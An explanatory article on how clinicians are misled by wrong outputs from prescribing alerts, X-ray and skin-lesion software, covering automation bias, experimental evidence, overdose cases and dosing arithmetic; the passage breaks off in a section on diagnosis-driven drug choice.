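# How clinicians are misled by machine outputs in drug dosing, feeding-tube checks and skin-lesion diagnosis

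## How a wrong machine output becomes a clinical error

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a warning, suggestion or classification for a particular patient. Its most established use is in prescribing, where programs check each order against fixed rules about doses, allergies and interactions. Newer programs use machine learning, in which an algorithm learns from thousands of labelled examples to distinguish, say, a melanoma from a mole. Clinicians also ask large language models questions. These are AI systems that generate text.

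In most studies, software that supports clinical decisions improves them. But when its output is wrong, a clinician may abandon a correct decision or overlook a problem that the software missed. Clinicians face this risk in different ways in three routine tasks: choosing a drug, its dose and its route; checking on an X-ray that a nasogastric tube, a thin feeding tube passed through the nose, ends in the stomach; and telling psoriasis, a chronic inflammation of the skin, from skin cancer.

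### Three cases and the terms that describe them

The first of three invented patients has rheumatoid arthritis, and her doctor intends to prescribe 15 mg of methotrexate once a week, a normal schedule. The prescribing software suggests 15 mg once a day, which can be fatal. The doctor assumes the software uses newer guidance than she remembers, so she signs the prescription for the daily dose without checking a drug reference.

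The second patient needs tube feeding. Late in a night shift, the X-ray software displays "tube in stomach", although the tip of the tube is in the right lung. The junior doctor has two other patients waiting and cannot remember the software ever being wrong about a tube, so he lets the feed start without opening the image.

The third patient has a red, scaly patch on her shin. Her general practitioner thinks it is psoriasis and photographs it, and an app labels the photo "benign". The patch is actually Bowen's disease, an early skin cancer still confined to the outermost layer of skin. He prescribes a steroid cream and does not arrange a biopsy.

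The methotrexate order shows automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines it more loosely as the tendency to over-rely on automation. The doctor acted on wrong advice, which is a commission error. Her case is also a false conflict, because the machine was wrong and contradicted a clinician who was right. A false conflict does no damage if the clinician keeps to her own answer, but this doctor made a harmful switch, from a right answer to a wrong one.

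The feeding-tube error came from automation complacency, which means monitoring a machine less closely because it has usually been right. The doctor made an omission error, missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. Starting the feed was an act, but researchers generally class errors that follow a false all-clear as omissions. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) lists the conditions under which people are least likely to catch a machine's error: the system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are near the end of a shift. All three applied to the night doctor. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, and researchers disagree on where one ends and the other begins. A workable distinction is that complacency arises when people divide their attention among tasks, while automation bias can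 affect someone who has only one decision to make and is looking directly at the advice.

In the case of the patch on the shin, the clinician did not change his diagnosis. It was already wrong, and the machine's wrong output matched it, which is a false confirmation. Nothing in the encounter prompts him to look again, and he probably leaves more confident than he was at the start. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* similarly notes that random errors will likely go unnoticed when the tool's output matches the physician's judgment.

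Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler (2024) focused on false confirmation and false conflict in their comment on a skin-cancer experiment. They added the true conflict error, in which a mistaken clinician overrides correct software. In their *Reply to* Rosenbacke and colleagues, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) accepted the scheme but objected that listing only errors is misleading, because one must also count the decisions that each kind of disagreement corrected. Their version has eight outcomes. A later lung-cancer study, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, sorts oncologists' decisions the same way.

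### The path from input to action

An error can enter before the software computes anything. If someone types a weight in pounds into a field for kilograms, the program correctly calculates the dose for a patient about 2.2 times as heavy. Image software can fail in a subtler way when the images it receives differ from those used to train it, which Challen and colleagues call distributional shift. They cite an eye-scan system that worked on images from one make of scanner but failed on images from another until its developers added a correction. They also predict, plausibly, that a skin-cancer program trained on lesions doctors had already chosen to biopsy would do worse in screening the general population, where both the lesions and the risk differ.

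The next chance to stop the error is when the software reports its result. Given an unfamiliar image, it may still return a confident "low risk", which Challen and colleagues call an unsafe failure mode. They propose that the program withhold its answer when its confidence is low or its information incomplete, an approach known as selective prediction. This protects only against errors for which the program's own confidence estimate is low.

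Once the error reaches a clinician, their chance of catching it depends on what they look at. The night doctor read three words of text and never saw the X-ray. According to Challen and colleagues, automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. A normal result also requires no further work, which makes it easy to accept.

Verification means checking the output against independent evidence, such as a drug reference, the X-ray itself or a biopsy. Asking the same software again does not count. The effort required differs greatly between the three tasks. Checking a drug reference takes a minute. Opening the X-ray takes a click, but reading it takes skill. A biopsy involves a needle, a scar and days of waiting. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on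 an annotation task and corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. The task was not clinical, but clinicians on busy wards have the same incentive to avoid extra work.

Staff can sometimes correct a wrong decision after it has been signed. A pharmacist can query daily methotrexate before dispensing it, and a nurse can query it before giving it. The practitioner can see the patch again in six weeks, and Bowen's disease usually grows slowly enough for the delay to do little harm. Feed running into a lung can do serious harm quickly, so nearly all the safeguards for the tube have to come before the pump starts.

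### From flight simulators to electrocardiograms

Psychologists who studied pilots named automation bias in the 1990s. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) describes a simulated flight task that Skitka and colleagues gave to students. Those with an unreliable automated aid made more errors than those with no aid, and people often followed the aid even after a warning that it was fallible. The aviation results are not fully consistent. Skitka's group found more commission than omission errors in two studies, whereas another experiment found omission errors in 55% of opportunities and no commission errors. Some experiments on complacency also found that people monitored a less reliable aid better because they expected it to fail.

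Many electrocardiographs print a computer interpretation beside the heart tracing. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a mistaken computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in a tenth of cases the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

The systematic review by Goddard and colleagues was the first to gather this evidence with a focus on healthcare. Of 13,821 papers, 74 studies met its criteria. Only four healthcare studies were similar enough to pool. Three concerned electrocardiograms, and one tested how well nurses spotted errors in orders for children's infusions. Participants made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 opportunities (54%) when shown erroneous computer output, and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95%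 confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Many participants would have made the error anyway, so the raw share who "followed" wrong advice greatly overstates the advice's effect.

Harmful switches, in which a clinician abandons a correct answer after seeing the machine's output, are a cleaner measure because they require a record of what the clinician thought beforehand. They occurred in 6% to 11% of cases in the four studies that reported them. In one of these studies, which tested two diagnostic programs, physicians gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. Goddard notes a serious limitation, that the studies rarely stated how often the software was right. Later experimenters planted the wrong advice themselves. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) did this in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, and Dratsch and colleagues did it with mammograms. *Augmentation or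 erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls the mammogram study the clearest experimental estimate.

### When fallible software helps

The software's accuracy matters so much because it determines how often each kind of switch can occur. For a decision with two possible answers, let *a* be the clinician's accuracy alone and *s* the software's accuracy. Let *b* be the rate of helpful switches, or how often a clinician who is wrong changes answers when the software is right. Let *h* be the rate of harmful switches, or how often a clinician who is right changes answers when the software is wrong. Suppose for now that the clinician's and software's errors are independent and that the clinician never changes an answer that matches the software's.

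| Clinician alone | Software | Share of all decisions | Share that ends right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | *as* | *as* |
| Wrong | Right (true conflict) | (1 − *a*)*s* | (1 − *a*)*sb* |
| Right | Wrong (false conflict) | *a*(1 − *s*) | *a*(1 − *s*)(1 − *h*) |
| Wrong | Wrong (false confirmation) | (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) | 0 |

Adding up the last column gives the accuracy of the clinician with the software:

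*A* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*sb* − *a*(1 − *s*)*h*

Suppose a clinician is right 80% of the time, with *b* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.3. If the software is right 90% of the time, helpful switches add 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 and harmful ones subtract 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.024, so *A* is 0.866. If the software is right only half the time, the gain shrinks to 0.05, the loss grows to 0.12, and *A* falls to 0.73, which is worse than the clinician alone. The software breaks even when it is right about 71% of the time. For a clinician who is right 95% of the time, the break-even point rises to about 92%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

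Goddard's own experiment fits the formula well, partly because its design satisfied the first assumption. She gave 26 general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios each and randomly chose 30% of the scenarios to come with wrong advice. Accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. Helpful switches made up 13.1% of all decisions and harmful ones 5.2%, which implies a *b* of about 0.38 and an *h* of about 0.34, so these doctors were almost as ready to follow bad advice as good advice.

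Outside such designs, doctors and software probably don't err independently, because a blurred photograph or an unusual lesion can mislead both. Wies and colleagues published a table of results from a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge a fixed set of images, usually with and without software. The 109 physicians made 1,508 decisions on whether a lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. They were right 70% of the time on lesions that the software classified correctly, and 49% of the time on those it got wrong. Physician and software were both wrong in 150 decisions, compared with about 100 expected if their errors were independent. Wies and colleagues call the physicians' and the software's correctness independent because the physicians gave their first diagnosis before seeing any advice. This rules out influence by the software, but a poor image or an unusual lesion could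 still have misled both.

Let *d* be the share of decisions in which both the clinician and the software err, beyond the (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) expected if their errors were independent. Each kind of conflict then becomes rarer by *d*, and *A* falls by *d*(*b* − *h*). In the earlier example, with the clinician at 80% and the software at 90%, suppose the clinician also errs in eight of the ten decisions per hundred that the software gets wrong. Accuracy falls only from 0.866 to 0.854, but false confirmations rise from 2 to 8 per hundred decisions. They then make up more than half of the remaining errors, and a clinician who double-checks only when the software disagrees will catch none of them.

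The melanoma data violate the other assumption too. With the measured values (*a* = 0.66, *s* = 0.80, *b* = 0.55, *h* = 0.44), the formula predicts an accuracy of 75.6%, but the physicians reached 72.6%. Most of the gap comes from answers that changed even though the software agreed with them. Of these, 58 went from right to wrong and 19 from wrong to right. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations from the software may have put physicians off. The physicians may also have simply been inconsistent, since at least two weeks passed between the two readings of each lesion.

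The same table can be used to check the prediction about strong clinicians. The 15 best physicians made 26 errors in 205 decisions without the software and 38 with it. Some of that rise may be chance, because these physicians were selected on the same unaided scores that serve as the baseline, and those who were lucky in the first round would tend to do worse in the second even without the software.

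### What "accurate" leaves out

A single accuracy figure does not show whether the software's errors are mostly missed cases or false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of cases that a test classifies correctly, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it classifies correctly. Both depend on what a study counts as a case. If misplaced feeding tubes are the cases, the share of misplaced tubes that the software flags is its sensitivity. If correctly placed tubes are the cases, that same share is its specificity, so a reader who misses the definition can confuse the two.

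A clinician with a result on the screen needs to know how likely it is to be right. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't give this probability, called the predictive value, because it also depends on how common the condition is. If skin-cancer software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 200 of 1,000 lesions at a specialist clinic are cancers, the software flags 180 cancers and 80 harmless lesions, so a warning is right 69% of the time. In a population where 10 of 1,000 lesions are cancers, it flags 9 cancers and 99 harmless lesions, so a warning is right 8% of the time. The label "benign" is then right in 891 of 892 cases, but much of that accuracy comes from the rarity of cancer, since a program that called every lesion benign would be right 99% of the time. When a danger is rare, clinicians therefore see a long run of correct all-clears and become complacent.

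A missed melanoma also lowers accuracy by the same amount as a needless biopsy. Challen and colleagues point out that dermatologists err on the side of caution when a lesion might be malignant, which protects their patients but lowers their apparent accuracy. Software will err in the same direction only if its developers train it to treat a missed melanoma as the more serious error.

### Mistaken reliance and bad luck

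A clinician who makes a harmful switch may still have relied on the software reasonably. If the clinician is right 80% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree in 26 of every 100 decisions, and the software is right in 18 of those. A clinician who knew these figures and had nothing else to go on would do best to accept the software's answer every time. This would raise accuracy to 90%, but it would also increase harmful switches from 2.4 to 8 per hundred decisions. If the software were right only 50% of the time, the two would disagree in 50 decisions and the software would be right in only 10 of them, so always accepting its answer would lower accuracy to 50%.

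Whether a clinician was wrong to rely on a machine output depends on what the clinician knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians accept a recommendation only when trust in it is warranted. Whether trust is warranted depends on the machine's average accuracy, the evidence in the particular case, how easy the output is to check and the harm that a check might prevent.

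By that standard, the night doctor was wrong to rely on the software, even if it was right about 99 tubes in 100, because the doctor could easily have opened the image and a misplaced tube could kill the patient. The doctor who signed for daily methotrexate had an even stronger reason to check, because her own knowledge contradicted what was on the screen. The general practitioner's decision is harder to judge. If the patient had typical psoriasis on both elbows and the practitioner arranged to see the patch again, he may have reasoned well and been unlucky. But if it was a single patch that had already failed to respond to treatment, the label "benign" was a poor reason to delay the biopsy.

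## Prescribing alerts that miss errors or warn wrongly

Most prescribing software checks a clinician's order against stored rules rather than proposing a drug or dose. An alert appears if the order breaks a rule; otherwise the clinician sees nothing and moves on. The absence of an alert is also an output, and clinicians tend to read it as "no problem found", even if the program had no means of finding the problem.

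### How a rule produces a warning or a silence

An alert rule combines details of the order, such as the drug, dose, route and frequency, with details from the patient's record, such as weight, allergies and other medicines. One Swiss hospital built a tool to detect overdoses of paracetamol, a common painkiller. The tool has two 24-hour limits for adults, 4 g in total and 60 mg per kilogram of body weight (Cabrera-Diaz, Zaugg and colleagues, 2020, *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose*). The weight-based limit protects small patients. A 50 kg woman who takes 1 g four times a day stays within the 4 g limit but exceeds her weight-based limit of 3 g.

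Such a check could fail to flag her order in several ways. If the hospital had stored only the 4 g limit and not the weight-based one, no alert would appear. Nor would one appear if someone had entered the weight-based limit as 90 mg per kilogram instead of 60 mg, because her limit would then be 4.5 g. Even with the correct rule, her recorded weight could be out of date. If she weighed 70 kg before her illness and nobody has weighed her since, the program would calculate a limit of 4.2 g.

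The same faults can produce false warnings. If an 80 kg man's record says he weighs 50 kg, an ordinary dose will trigger an alert. If a patient's record lists an upset stomach as a penicillin allergy, every order for penicillin will trigger one. The program cannot warn about a real allergy that nobody recorded, or about an interaction with a drug that another hospital prescribed and this one never entered. The screen looks the same whether or not data are missing.

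Weight matters most in children, because doctors usually calculate their doses per kilogram. *Weighty Mistake*, a case commentary on PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites an analysis of errors reported in 2006 and 2007. In that analysis, a third of the medication errors in children involved a wrong dose or quantity, a much larger share than in adults, and 2.5% of those dosing errors harmed the child.

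How alerts look also affects how clinicians respond to them. *Reducing Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight et al., 2019) describes a record system that opened alerts in a new window when a clinician tried to sign all the orders from a session. The clinician had to respond before continuing. Warnings about duplicates, allergies and interactions for the same drug appeared together in identical type and colour, and the clinician could dismiss them with an "Override" button.

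### What students did when the alerts were wrong

Lyell and colleagues tested the effects of missing alerts and false alerts in the same experiment. They recruited 120 students in the final two years of medical degrees in Australia and gave each of them nine invented patients, with a short history and a list of drugs to prescribe on a simulated system. In every scenario, one drug was dangerous for that patient and the rest were safe. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant. The students had to prescribe every drug except those they believed to be errors. They could consult a standard drug reference, the Australian Medicines Handbook, within the system.

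Each student worked with correct support, incorrect support and no support. Correct support raised an alert only on the dangerous drug. Incorrect support missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alert on a safe one. With no support, the students knew that the software was checking nothing. The researchers combined each condition with three versions of the task: a short scenario with three drugs, a short scenario with an interruption, and a long scenario with eight drugs. The interruption was a dose calculation that the student had to answer before continuing. All the students were told beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check against the reference.

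An omission error here meant prescribing the dangerous drug, and a commission error meant leaving out a safe drug. The table shows the share of students who made each error.

| Task | Omission: no support | Omission: correct support | Omission: incorrect support | Commission: no support | Commission: incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Short, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
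| Long | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

The paper's abstract states that incorrect support increased omission errors by 33.3%, 24.5% and 26.7%, and gives 65.8%, 53.5% and 51.7% for commission errors. All six figures are percentage-point differences from the condition without support. In the short scenarios, for instance, omission errors rose by 33.3 points, a relative increase of 73%. The commission figures are easy to misread because the abstract's wording suggests that 65.8% of students made the error, but 69.2% did.

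The paper also reports that incorrect support increased prescribing errors by 86.6%, from 320 to 597. These counts include errors that the researchers did not plant, mostly slips in copying out the order. They also come from different numbers of scenarios, 324 without support and 356 with incorrect support, so the increase per scenario is closer to 70%.

Correct alerts cut omission errors by 38 to 47 points. Students still overrode a correct alert in 8.3% of scenarios, often reasoning that the drug treated one of the patient's complaints or that the dose was the patient's usual one.

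Neither interruptions nor longer scenarios made students more prone to follow the software's errors, which surprised the researchers. But the experiment was a weak test of both. Without support, students missed about as many errors in the short scenarios as in the long ones, so the long ones may not have been much harder. After an interruption, the half-finished order was still on the screen, so students could see where they were. The interruption also appeared only while a student was viewing drug information, and the researchers dropped the scenarios in which it never appeared. This removed 36 scenarios without support but only 4 with incorrect support, so the comparison probably over-represents students who looked things up.

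### What the students checked

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used the system's logs of every reference page the students opened to find out what each student had verified. They excluded the interrupted scenarios.

| Situation | Opened the relevant page | Error rate if opened | Error rate if not opened |
|---|---|---|---|
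| Dangerous drug, no support | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous drug, correct alert | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous drug, no alert from incorrect support | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe drug, false alert | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

(The identical error rates in the last two rows are a coincidence and come from different counts.)

Students opened the reference page for nearly half of the drugs that the software flagged, rightly or wrongly, but for fewer than one in six of the dangerous drugs that it missed. This was partly because each alert gave direct access to the drug's reference page.

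Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused the extra errors, but their figures suggest that it caused only some of them. If students who got no alert from the incorrect software had opened the right page only 15.4% of the time, but had otherwise done as well as students without support, they would have missed the dangerous drug in about 54% of scenarios (0.154 × 35.4% + 0.846 × 57.5%). They actually missed it in 77%, compared with 47% for students without support. The calculation is rough because students chose whether to look, but it suggests that unopened pages don't explain most of the increase. Among students who opened nothing, those without support still caught 42.5% of the errors, presumably from their own knowledge, while those with incorrect support caught 17.2%.

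One explanation is that students who had software to rely on thought less about what they saw, which psychologists who study automation call "looking but not seeing". The time students spent on the reference is some evidence for this. In scenarios where they opened any of its pages, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no software support, 26.6% with incorrect support and 18.2% with correct support. Students who missed a dangerous drug spent slightly less of their time on the reference than those who caught one (24.7% against 28.4%).

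A separate analysis of the same experiment examined whether high cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes, was a cause of automation bias. Lyell and colleagues report that students who made omission errors had a lower load than those who did not, while load did not differ for commission errors. They interpret the lower load as students putting less effort into the task. It could also result from missing the error, since a student who notices no problem has nothing to puzzle over. Either way, the finding does not fit the common belief that clinicians miss software errors mainly because they are overloaded.

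The experiment's design is another possible explanation. Whenever the software missed a dangerous drug, it also raised a false alert on a safe one. A student who had worked out that every patient had one dangerous drug could have assumed it was the flagged one and stopped looking. Because the missing alert and the false alert always occurred together, the experiment cannot show how many students a missing alert alone would have misled. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two kinds of error.

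### From the simulation to the ward

The students were novices who missed about half of the planted errors when they worked alone. Most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and few had any training in electronic prescribing. Experienced prescribers would recognise more of the dangerous drugs without help. They would also see far fewer serious errors, since most real orders contain none. A pharmacist and a nurse would still handle each order afterwards.

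In other ways the simulation was easier than real work. The students had no time limit and no other patients waiting, had just been warned that the software could be wrong, and could open the reference with one click. The software was wrong in half of the scenarios in which it was switched on, often enough to make an attentive student suspicious. Lyell and colleagues note that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. More accurate software would make fewer errors, but clinicians might therefore miss a larger share of them.

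Studies of practising clinicians found similar problems. The general practitioners in Goddard's experiment also made harmful switches. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, working prescribers raised the risk of relying too heavily on the software and complained that excessive alerts distracted them. The harm from missing alerts probably does carry over to practice, though there is no reason to expect it to be the same size. However, practising clinicians do not make commission errors the way the students did, about two-thirds of whom obeyed a false alert.

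### Overridden warnings and trusted silence

Harvard Gazette's *Clinicians override most medication safety alerts* reports a study of 3.5 million electronic prescriptions that 2,872 clinicians in three US states wrote between January and September 2006. About one prescription in 15 produced an alert, and nearly all of the 233,537 alerts concerned drug interactions. The clinicians overrode more than 90% of the interaction alerts and 77% of the allergy alerts. They often dismissed even high-severity alerts about drugs that specialists commonly use together, and they were less likely to accept an alert if the patient had taken the drug before.

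Many of these overrides may have been right. PSNet summarises a study of hospital inpatients in which clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts over three years. Almost all the overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about the patient's kidney function or age were not. PSNet also summarises a study in which antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts were associated with dosing errors, and in many cases an overdose reached the patient and caused symptoms. An override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of safety, because it counts both appropriate and inappropriate overrides.

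Clinicians tend to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many, a problem usually called alert fatigue. According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*, it grows with exposure to alerts and with heavier use of electronic ordering. But in a 2017 study of primary care clinicians, which PSNet also summarises, clinicians overrode more alerts when a single patient triggered several, while their overall workload and having seen the same alert before made no difference. If this holds elsewhere, clinicians may miss important warnings less because they grow numb to alerts over the years than because they have to pick out one important warning among several for the same patient.

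Clinicians learn from ordinary experience both to dismiss alerts and to trust orders that trigger none. If a program checks 1,000 orders, 10 of them dangerous, and flags 6 of those 10 along with 60 harmless orders, alerts appear on 6.6% of orders, the same rate as in the 2006 prescriptions. Only 6 of the 66 alerts (9%) are correct, while 930 of the 934 unflagged orders (99.6%) are safe. A clinician who overrides every alert and accepts every unflagged order will sign 990 safe orders and rarely get feedback that something is wrong, yet all 10 dangerous orders will go through.

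About 99.6% of orders without an alert are safe, but this is mainly because dangerous orders are rare, just as a "benign" label is usually right where cancer is rare. An order chosen at random has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous, and an order without an alert still has a chance of about 1 in 230.

Both habits also save effort. Overriding an alert takes a click, whereas investigating it may take several minutes. When no alert appears, accepting the order takes no effort, while checking for missed errors means choosing which of many orders to look up without any hint from the software. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, lists among the causes of automation bias the preference for the least mental effort and the belief that a machine analyses better than a person does. Even a prescriber who overrides nine alerts out of ten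 can hold that belief, thinking the program far too cautious but still assuming that anything really dangerous would set it off.

### A dose multiplied by body weight

*The Digital Doctor*, by Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, centers on a 2013 overdose at his own hospital. According to MDedge, the patient was a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease who had come in for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he was due a single dose of Septra, a brand of the common antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, but received 38½ times that amount.

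According to EyeWorld, the ordering system defaulted to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kg, but the person entering the dose meant milligrams. The program therefore multiplied a complete dose by the boy's weight. A double-strength tablet contains 160 mg of trimethoprim. If the order was for one such tablet and the boy weighed 38.5 kg, entering "160" would have produced a dose of 6,160 mg, or exactly 38½ tablets. That weight would also explain why the default applied to a 16-year-old. If he had weighed more than 40 kg, the same entry would presumably have produced the right dose.

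Published accounts differ on some details. Wachter, in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), describes 39 pills instead of the correct one, while PSNet calls it a 38-fold overdose. Both are evidently rounding 38½. The Hospitalist attributes the error to a wrong number in a single field, but according to EyeWorld the number was right and the unit was wrong, in which case a colleague who reread only the number would have missed the error.

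The software warned about the dose. EyeWorld reports that a pharmacist entered it and saw the alert. PSNet focuses on the ordering physician and reports that colleagues had advised this doctor to "just ignore the alerts". PSNet's version is more plausible, because doctors normally write such orders and pharmacists then review them. The Hospitalist adds that the system flagged the excessive dose at each stage and that each time a person decided to keep it. Rosenbacke and colleagues' term for overriding correct warnings in this way is "true conflict errors".

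The order then went to a dispensing robot, which counted out the tablets. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) observes that twenty years earlier, a pharmacist counting out 38½ pills for a single dose would probably have questioned the order. Counting by hand was never meant as a safety check, but it gave pharmacists a chance to notice absurd orders, which the hospital lost when it automated the task.

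On the ward, the nurse found the quantity strange and wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. She scanned the bar code on the first pill. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) describes how the scan showed that the intended dose was 39 pills. She unwrapped them, filling half a cup, and he swallowed them all. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

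A bar-code scan compares the drug in the nurse's hand with the order. It can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but not a wrong order, because it treats the order as correct. The nurse was looking for verification, but the scan only confirmed that the pills matched the mistaken order. Her best independent evidence of the error was the half cup of pills and her sense that nobody takes that many. Calling the doctor or checking a drug reference would have settled the matter. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) mentions two pressures that made this less likely: staff were hurrying to keep up, and some feared looking incompetent if they questioned an order.

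A doctor and a pharmacist had clicked past correct computer warnings, and the nurse then deferred to a computer that was wrong. She had good reason to, given what she knew. Both of them had apparently approved the dose, and the scan matched it. She had no way of knowing that they had dismissed the warnings. Wachter told UCSF that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and he does not conclude that hospitals should return to paper.

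PSQH's *Case study* describes a doctor at DeKalb Medical who ordered 100 mg of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug with a usual maximum of 10 mg a day, without questioning another physician's error in the patient's file. The system alerted the pharmacist who reviewed the order, but the pharmacist also missed the error. The hospital's pharmacy director cited the many false alarms as a reason.

Gupta (2026), a physician and pharmacist at Johns Hopkins Medicine, describes a more recent case in which a two-year-old died in 2024 from an overdose of potassium phosphate, a mineral supplement, after a hospital missed a decimal point in the dose. MDLinx's *Child dies from overdose due to medical error*, which appears to describe the same death, cites reports that the pharmacy system had issued a red-flag warning about the dose and that no one intervened. Those reports remain unproven and do not establish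 whether anyone read the warning before dismissing it.

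## Software that proposes the drug, dose or route

Some programs supply part of an order as well as checking it, sometimes before the clinician has decided what to order. A doctor who has already decided on 240 mg may notice if the screen shows 600 mg, but a doctor who sees 600 mg first has no dose of her own to compare it with.

Three kinds of software propose a drug, dose or route. A dosing calculator applies a published formula to details such as the patient's weight and kidney function. Pharmacokinetic software starts with a mathematical model of how a typical patient absorbs and removes a drug, then adjusts it to fit the drug levels measured in a particular patient's blood. Hospitals use it for drugs such as vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at levels not far above those that cure an infection. A large language model can propose a drug, dose and route together, even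 if nobody has entered the patient's weight.

A pharmacist can redo a calculator's arithmetic in a minute. Most pharmacists couldn't redo a pharmacokinetic fit by hand, but they can compare the drug levels the model predicted with those the laboratory measured. A language model may show its calculation, but the calculation can be as wrong as the dose, so the clinician has to check the dose against a drug reference.

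### The parts of an order

An order specifies at least a drug, dose, unit, route and interval. The table shows a plausible error in each. The first row uses two real drugs with similar names. The other rows use an invented drug with a target average level of 10 mg per litre of blood.

| Part | Intended order | Wrong order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Hydroxyzine, for itching | Hydralazine, for high blood pressure | Blood pressure may fall; the itching continues |
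| Dose | 240 mg into a vein every 12 hours | 600 mg into a vein every 12 hours | 2.5 times the target level |
| Unit | 20 mg per hour by continuous infusion | 20 mL per hour of a solution with 5 mg in each mL | 5 times the target level |
| Route | 480 mg by mouth every 12 hours | 480 mg into a vein every 12 hours | Twice the target level |
| Interval | 240 mg into a vein every 12 hours | 240 mg into a vein every 6 hours | Twice the target level |

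Each wrong order could be normal for another patient or another drug, so none would look as obviously wrong to a nurse as the half cup of tablets in the San Francisco overdose.

The doses in the table come from a standard formula for a drug that a patient takes repeatedly:

*maintenance dose = target average concentration × clearance × interval / bioavailability*

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. Bioavailability is the fraction of a dose that reaches the bloodstream, which is 1 for a drug injected into a vein. The formula relies on the fact that, once levels have settled, the amount entering the blood in each interval equals the amount the body removes.

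Suppose a patient clears 2 litres an hour. Her intravenous dose is 10 × 2 × 12 / 1 = 240 mg every 12 hours. If the calculator uses last week's kidney result, from before her kidneys began to fail, and that result implies a clearance of 5 litres an hour, the formula gives 600 mg. Because she clears only 2 litres an hour, her average level will settle at 600 / (2 × 12) = 25 mg/L instead of 10. An outdated result can also make the dose too low. A patient whose kidneys have recovered might get 240 mg when he needs 600 mg. His level would average 4 mg/L, and if the drug is an antibiotic, the infection may survive.

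A careful pharmacist who repeats the calculation with a clearance of 5 litres an hour will also get 600 mg and may feel reassured. Checking the date of the kidney result would reveal the problem.

Pharmacokinetic software can correct a wrong estimate of clearance by using the patient's own drug levels, but it depends on staff recording the right times. Suppose the invented drug spreads through 20 litres of body fluid and the first patient gets 240 mg by rapid injection every 12 hours. After a few doses, her level swings between about 17 mg/L just after an injection and 5 mg/L just before the next. A nurse takes blood two hours after an injection, and the laboratory correctly reports 14 mg/L. If the record wrongly places the sample just before the next dose, the patient seems to clear the drug very slowly. Software that relied on this level alone would calculate a clearance of about 1 litre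 an hour and propose about 120 mg, half of what she needs. Many programs also weigh a single surprising level against what is usual in similar patients, which reduces the error but does not eliminate it.

A route error changes the last term of the formula. If only half of a swallowed dose reaches the blood, the oral dose is 240 / 0.5 = 480 mg. Injecting those 480 mg doubles the patient's exposure, and swallowing the intravenous dose of 240 mg halves it. A rule-based alert may miss the overdose, because a program that stores one maximum dose per drug has to allow 480 mg for patients who take it by mouth. The formula also doesn't account for whether the route is safe. Vincristine, a cancer drug for injection into a vein, is nearly always fatal when injected into the spinal fluid.

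### When a false diagnosis selects the drug

A correct dose doesn't help a patient who should not be taking the drug. Software often influences the choice of drug by suggesting a diagnosis. For example, if software interprets an electrocardiogram (ECG) as showing atrial fibrillation, the doctor may prescribe an anticoagulant, which lowers the risk of stroke but makes bleeding more likely.

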